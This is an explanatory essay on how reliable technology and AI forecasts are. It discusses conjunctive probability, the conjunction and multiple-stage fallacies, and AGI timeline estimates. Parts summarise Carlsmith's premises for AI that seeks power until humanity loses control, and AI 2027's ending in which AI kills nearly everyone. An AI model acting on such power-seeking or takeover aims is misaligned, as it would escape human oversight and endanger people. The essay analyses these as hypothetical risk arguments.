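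| Forecaster | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, leaving out the unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Kahn and Wiener | About 45 | About 55 | – | 45% |

Clarke wrongly predicted that factories would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. Of the forecasts that Arb considered most difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Independent scoring also matters. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78 percent of the time. Outside assessors rated about as many of his 1999 forecasts for 2009 false or weakly false as true or weakly true, and they rated 52 percent of his forecasts for 2019 flatly false.

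A rate of 45 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how surprising the forecasts were when people made them. It also mostly measures claims that something would happen. The best evidence on claims that something would not happen is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compares American predictions with what followed. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. This is evidence against Clarke's idea that pessimists are especially likely to be wrong, although predicting no change is a weaker claim than calling change impossible.

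Wise also found that expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy. However, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Short-term forecasts were more accurate, and forecasts that got the timing wrong were as likely to be too late as too early.

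Computing seems to be easier to forecast than most fields. Albright's judges accepted about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication and fewer than half of those in other fields. He attributes the difference to sustained trends in computing. Fye and colleagues found a similar advantage for computers and robots but could not explain it. These findings support forecasts about the cost of computing more than forecasts about what machines will be able to do with it, which is the kind Simon got wrong.

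### Allowing for a flawed argument

Track records give only a rough idea of how much to trust forecasters in general. For a particular argument, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a correction. An expert who calculates the probability of an event is really giving its probability if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and it isn't. These cases can't both occur, so their probabilities add:

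P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an event (X) is impossible if a certain argument is sound (A), so P(X | A) = 0. If you think the argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and would give the event a 30 percent chance if it is not, then P(X) = 0 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3 percent. If the argument is 99 percent likely to be sound, the chance is 0.3 percent, and if it is 50 percent likely to be sound, the chance is 15 percent.

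The 30 percent is necessary because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Before an American particle accelerator called RHIC opened, physicists put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating a strange form of matter below two in a billion per year. Five years after it opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument had overstated how much the Earth's survival so far shows about safety, since nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. When they repaired the argument, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year.

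Arguments fail often enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. The RHIC argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. That is more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at another accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, below 10^-40, though nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

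Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail.

- The theory can be wrong or incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. Rutherford's mistake was of this kind.
- The model, which applies the theory to a particular case, can leave something out. Newcomb's left out speed. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the true figure at about one ton and blames Campbell's assumptions about the route and the acceleration, because his mathematics was faultless.
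- The calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments are each 90 percent likely to be sound and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. In the earlier example, the probability of the event would then fall from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. But if both arguments assume that chips are made of silicon, the discovery of a better material would invalidate both.

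One objection is that this reasoning makes everything seem dangerous, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel, as in Hansson's symmetry test. A more practical problem is that the 90 percent and the 30 percent are both guesses, and the formula can't make them more accurate. It does show that anyone who gives an event no chance must be certain either that the argument against it is sound or that the event would be impossible even if the argument were unsound.

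The same correction applies to arguments that something is inevitable, where P(X | A) is 1. With the same two guesses, P(X) = 1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.93, so the supposedly inevitable event has a 7 percent chance of not happening. However, arguments for inevitability usually deserve less than 90 percent confidence, because they have to rule out every obstacle, including any that nobody has noticed, whereas one unavoidable obstacle is enough to show that something is impossible. If the argument is only 50 percent likely to be sound, the event has a 65 percent chance of happening.

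### Which limits hold most firmly

Whether an impossibility argument is likely to be sound depends largely on the kind of limit it relies on. The list runs from the firmest limits to the weakest.

1. **Physical law.** Conservation of energy has survived tests in every branch of physics and engineering, so an error large enough to matter would probably have shown up by now. An argument is this firm only if it follows from the law alone. Newcomb's began with sound geometry and Smalley's first one with the real size of atoms, but both also assumed a particular design.
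2. **Theorem with its assumptions.** No experiment can overturn a correct proof, and where the assumptions clearly hold, as they do for sorting by comparison, a theorem is at least as firm as a law. It ranks second because the assumptions often don't match the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof, for example, is about learning from any possible data. An unproved conjecture, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, ranks lower still.
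3. **Engineering estimate.** An estimate like Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS chips holds for certain materials and designs, and engineers can change both. But it names the cause of the limit, so a critic can say what would have to change and how hard that would be.
4. **Trend.** A slowdown shows what has happened without showing why it must continue. Trends can be good guides to the next few years, as the computing forecasts suggest, but they don't forbid anything. More money or a new method can restart one.
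5. **Present failure.** Every invention was a present failure until someone made it work. Two weeks before Newcomb's article appeared, Samuel Langley's flying machine had crashed into the Potomac. In AI, models went from near zero to high scores on two versions of the ARC-AGI test. A failure means more if many well-funded groups have tried different methods for a long time.

People often present a limit as firmer than it is. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, and a dozen years after his death his biographer wrote that it would doubtless never be more than a theoretical possibility. Clarke blames the machine tools of Babbage's time, which could not make the parts precisely enough. Engineers later got around this limit of the period's technology by building computers from electronics.

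None of the main objections to the example scenario rests on a physical law or a theorem. The objections to claims A and C rest on engineering estimates of the electricity A needs and the time C's experiments would take, and the case against claim B depends mostly on trends in software research. Such objections can show that a claim is unlikely to come true by a certain date, but not that it is impossible. Suppose a critic is 90 percent sure that the experiments for claim C cannot fit into six months, and would give the claim a 5 percent chance if they can. The critic should then give claim C a chance of 10 percent of 5 percent, or 0.5 percent.

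## Estimating the probability of a scenario with many steps

The example scenario comes true only if claims A, B and C all do, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. This is the conjunction rule.

The rule for multiplying two probabilities extends to three steps if we estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

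Suppose, for illustration, that claim A has a 30 percent chance of coming true by 2036, that B has a 40 percent chance if A comes true, and that C has a 2 percent chance if both do. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.24 percent. The 40 percent applies to a world that already contains a million fast AI researchers, and B would be much less likely in today's world.

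Adding a fourth claim that is 90 percent likely given the other three lowers the scenario's probability to about 0.22 percent, though it may make the story more convincing.

### Why detail persuades

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

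The same thing happened with 245 Canadian students. They gave a 2.2 percent chance to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1 percent chance to a California earthquake causing such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman traced the error to the causal link between the two events. When they asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58 percent chose the second. When the second option instead combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man being over 55, only 29 percent made the mistake.

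One possible defence is that people read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one version. A better defence is that the first group had not thought of an invasion. In that case, 0.14 percent may have been too low rather than 0.47 percent too high. The two averages still conflict, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. Forecasters can go wrong by believing a vivid story or by overlooking a way for something to happen.

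The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors largely disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found that 65 percent of students made the error in the heart-attack problem when asked for percentages, but only 25 percent did when asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. A 2021 replication led by Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar found that frequencies did not eliminate the error where it occurred. Still, someone judging an AI scenario can imagine 1,000 possible futures and count how many remain after each step.

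Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In 1982, Larry Gregory and colleagues found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later.

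Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. People judge a description by how much evidence it brings to mind, compared with the evidence for the alternative:

Judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for its alternative)

Listing the parts of an event usually brings more evidence to mind. In one experiment, 120 Stanford students estimated what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent. But in 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples could lower the estimate.

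Working through detailed scenarios can lead experts, too, to overestimate probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists to do this for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent.

Writing down a probability for each step helps forecasters resist vivid stories, because each extra detail has to reduce the probability of the whole scenario. But a forecaster who lists ten ways for a project to fail and only one way for it to succeed may become too pessimistic.

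### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides an argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
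| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith published this figure in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Nobody can estimate such premises precisely enough to tell 40 percent from 45, but changes of that size would produce most of the increase. If each of the first five probabilities rises by an eighth, so that 40 percent becomes 45 and 80 becomes 90, the product rises to 9 percent.

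When other researchers reviewed the report using the same premises, their total probabilities ranged from 0.00002 percent (David Thorstad) to at least 77 percent (Nate Soares). The shared list of premises showed where they disagreed. For example, someone who accepts that powerful AI will exist by 2070 but expects it to be easy to control can identify exactly which premise should have a lower probability.

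### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known attempt to apply this method to AI timelines. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who has a doctorate in semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 10 to 45 percent.

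To meet the contest's standard, AI had to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" takes this to mean $25 an hour or less, including training and robot bodies. A system that wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it were too expensive to use widely. The paper lists ten conditions for meeting the standard and multiplies their probabilities.

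| Condition | Estimate in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Great progress, but weak learning on the job |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% | Largely true for digital tasks, unproven for physical ones |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Looks much likelier, though no system does every job |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Too early to grade |
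| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | Well ahead of the trend they used |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Not derailed so far |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | Not derailed so far |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Not derailed so far |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | Not derailed so far |

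The product is 0.4 percent.

The 16 percent for running costs matters most, and it depends on how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Their estimate includes a factor of about 1,000 because in one study it took a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single nerve cell, and a factor of about 100 because a nerve cell also computes when it does not fire. At 2023 prices, that much computation would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They allowed for the possibility that AI needs far less computation than a brain, and expected hardware to become 10 to 100 times cheaper.

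On Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same 2023 hardware would have cost $2.50 an hour, so the condition would already have been met. The prices of real models also suggest that 16 percent was too low. At ten tokens per second, the rate assumed earlier for human thought, an hour of work comes to 36,000 tokens. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so those tokens would cost 90 cents. Rereading instructions and notes would add to an agent's cost, and a model that could do every job might need many more tokens. But even 25 times the price, or $22.50 an hour, would be below the limit.

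Chips and power are easier to check. In early 2023 Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $4 billion a quarter and had been growing by about 50 percent a year, a pace that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called "blistering". At that pace it would have reached about $15 billion by the quarter that ended in July 2026. Fortune reported in August 2026 that it was $89 billion. Higher prices account for part of the difference, but the number of chips has also grown much faster than they expected. They were more accurate on price, expecting computing per dollar to improve by about 27 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 percent.

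Their pessimism about algorithms came partly from self-driving cars, radiology and the failure to simulate a worm. They noted in 2023 that self-driving cars had not affected the job market for taxi drivers. By April 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in a few American cities. That is well short of replacing human drivers everywhere, but it is progress in a field that had disappointed forecasters for decades.

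The last five conditions can hardly be graded yet, because sixteen of the twenty years remain. If the risk of a disruptive war were spread evenly over the period, reaching November 2026 without one would raise the probability of avoiding one from 70 percent to only about 74 percent.

If these results justify raising the learning and cost conditions to 90 percent each, the product becomes 5 percent. If chips and power also rise to 90 percent, it becomes about 10 percent. Those numbers are judgements too, and a good start on chips doesn't guarantee another sixteen years of growth. But a reasonable person could make these three revisions, and together they change the answer by a factor of about 25.

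### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each and concluded that his overall chance was about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used the forecast as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, making an outcome look improbable by dividing it into many stages. He describes three mistakes involved in the fallacy.

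The first mistake is to ignore how success at one stage changes the odds at the next. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 percent.

Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the project has a 0.6 percent chance of success. Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each step has a 90 percent chance of success if it is easy and a 30 percent chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 60 percent chance on average, but the chance that all ten succeed is now about 17 percent, which is half of 0.9^10 plus a negligible amount from the hard case.

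Multiplication gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The first step has a 60 percent chance. Its success makes it more likely that the problem is easy, so the second has a 75 percent chance, the third 84 and the fourth 88, with later steps approaching 90. A forecaster who used 60 percent for all ten steps would underestimate the scenario's probability by a factor of nearly 30, even though 60 percent is correct for each step taken alone.

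People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100 percent. If ten steps really have a 98 percent chance each, the whole scenario has an 82 percent chance. A cautious forecaster who writes 90 percent for each step, which feels like a small change, gets 35 percent.

The remaining mistake Yudkowsky describes is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. With the illustrative numbers for the example scenario, claim C has a 0.24 percent chance of coming true through A and B. But the researchers in claim A might build the molecular factory without first making their software a million times more efficient. If their chance of doing so is 1 percent, that route adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.18 percent, and C's total becomes 0.42 percent. The full three-part scenario stays at 0.24 percent, but a planner who is worried about the factory needs the 0.42 percent figure.

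Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection. They write that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that a sceptic should ask whether the method is fair. They reply that their conditions exclude few routes to AGI because they don't assume any particular algorithm. They also say they adjusted each estimate for the steps before it. For example, they raised the risk of war because a country that saw a rival close to AGI might attack. To show that the method can produce a high number, they applied it to 2100 and got 41 percent.

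The 2100 figure shows that multiplying probabilities doesn't always give a tiny answer, but it doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 are right. Some of them don't seem to be adjusted enough for the assumption that earlier steps succeeded. If AI costs less than $25 an hour to run, it can't need an enormous amount of computation, so chips should be easier to supply. By the paper's own figures, running enough of this AI to do a tenth of the world's work would take at most about 30 million wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. Yet the 46 percent chance given for supplying enough chips is an average over seven equally likely cases, three of which need 100 million wafers or more. Those cases make sense only if training needs far more chips than running. Without them, the average rises to 79 percent.

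An early reader of their essay found a similar problem in the first condition. The evidence for the 60 percent included many projects that failed for practical reasons, such as slow and expensive training. Later conditions counted slow training and high costs again.

Their defence is stronger against the critics' suggestion that early AGI would speed up the construction of chip factories and power plants. They answered that an AGI can't help build the resources needed to create it. Weaker AI can help, but they had experience with such systems and saw no sign of an explosion in construction.

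All these mistakes come from misapplying the formula, which is valid if the conditional probabilities are right and the steps are necessary. Splitting a step shouldn't change the result. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument a little differently, listing an AI's awareness of its own situation as a separate precondition. Someone who splits a 40 percent premise into two equally likely parts should give each about 63 percent, so that the product stays the same. A forecaster whose product falls with every split is making one of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by leaving out a necessary step, as in a version of the example scenario that goes straight from fast researchers to a factory.

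### AI 2027, a scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is one of the most detailed AI scenarios. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own research. In March 2027 the company has AI that programs better than the best human programmers, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone by 2030.

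AI 2027 dates its predictions, so they can be checked. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of 2025. The best score that summer was about 75 percent. In early 2026 its authors compared their numerical predictions for 2025 with the results and concluded that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later suggested about 75 percent. At 65 percent of the predicted pace from publication onward, the superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028 instead of March 2027. At 75 percent, it would arrive in late 2027. Both estimates assume that the later steps slip at the same rate as the earlier ones, which may not hold because the later steps depend on AI speeding up AI research.

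The blogger titotal, who also reviewed the work on diamondoid nanobots, criticised the forecasting model behind the scenario in June 2025. The model extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, whatever task length the model starts from. titotal objected that the forecasters gave little evidence for this curve and that it largely determined the result.

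This criticism is serious because an assumption that produces an infinite result at a fixed date needs strong support, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. The authors accepted some of titotal's corrections and replaced the model at the end of 2025. METR's measurements have since kept rising quickly, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That is fast, but a steady doubling time differs from the shrinking one that titotal criticised.

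Suppose a scenario makes 50 independent predictions, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. On average, 40 of them will come true, but the chance that all 50 do is about 1 in 70,000. A scenario can therefore get most of its predictions right even though it was very unlikely to come true as a whole, and a few wrong details don't refute its main claim. The predictions in *AI 2027* are not independent, so the whole scenario was more likely than this kind of calculation suggests, but nobody should have expected every month to go as described.

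*Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, as summarized in Longterm Wiki, explains that AI 2027's authors were never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, although newspapers reported their later forecasts as a retreat from that date. Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not) was 2028 when the scenario appeared. The title and the monthly detail probably made the 2027 date seem firmer than the authors thought it was, much as the invasion of Poland made a scenario seem more likely to the forecasters in Istanbul.

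### Why the forecasts are decades apart

Published forecasts for AGI range from the next few months to the second half of the century. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the prediction and gives reasons to doubt it. Other forecasters give later dates, and most define AGI differently.

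| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | One system passes a Turing test, a reading test and a university entrance exam, and learns a video game |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2025 | About 2030 | AGI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and hard exams, writes programs, and assembles a model car |
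| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 0.4% by 2043, 41% by 2100 | AI does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less |

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public. About 1,800 to 1,900 people answered each of these questions. Many of them probably answered both, so at least the four-year gap between Metaculus's two dates comes mostly from the different definitions.

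*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the latest expert figures. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If they do, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' forecast therefore implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, which is half of 80 percent.

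*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) argues that most debates about timelines are really about definitions. The best evidence for this is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023. The median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. But an occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Much of the 69-year gap must therefore come from the wording of the question rather than a real difference between the two events.

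AI researchers made an even clearer mistake in an earlier survey, from 2016. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that the respondents gave a later date for automating AI research than for automating all human tasks. AI research is one of those tasks, so it can't take longer to automate than all of them. This breaks the same rule as the answers in Istanbul, even though the respondents were forecasting their own field.

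Better definitions wouldn't remove all the error or disagreement in forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. In 2023, it had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend about eight weeks reading and debating the same arguments. At the end, both groups estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group's median was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.
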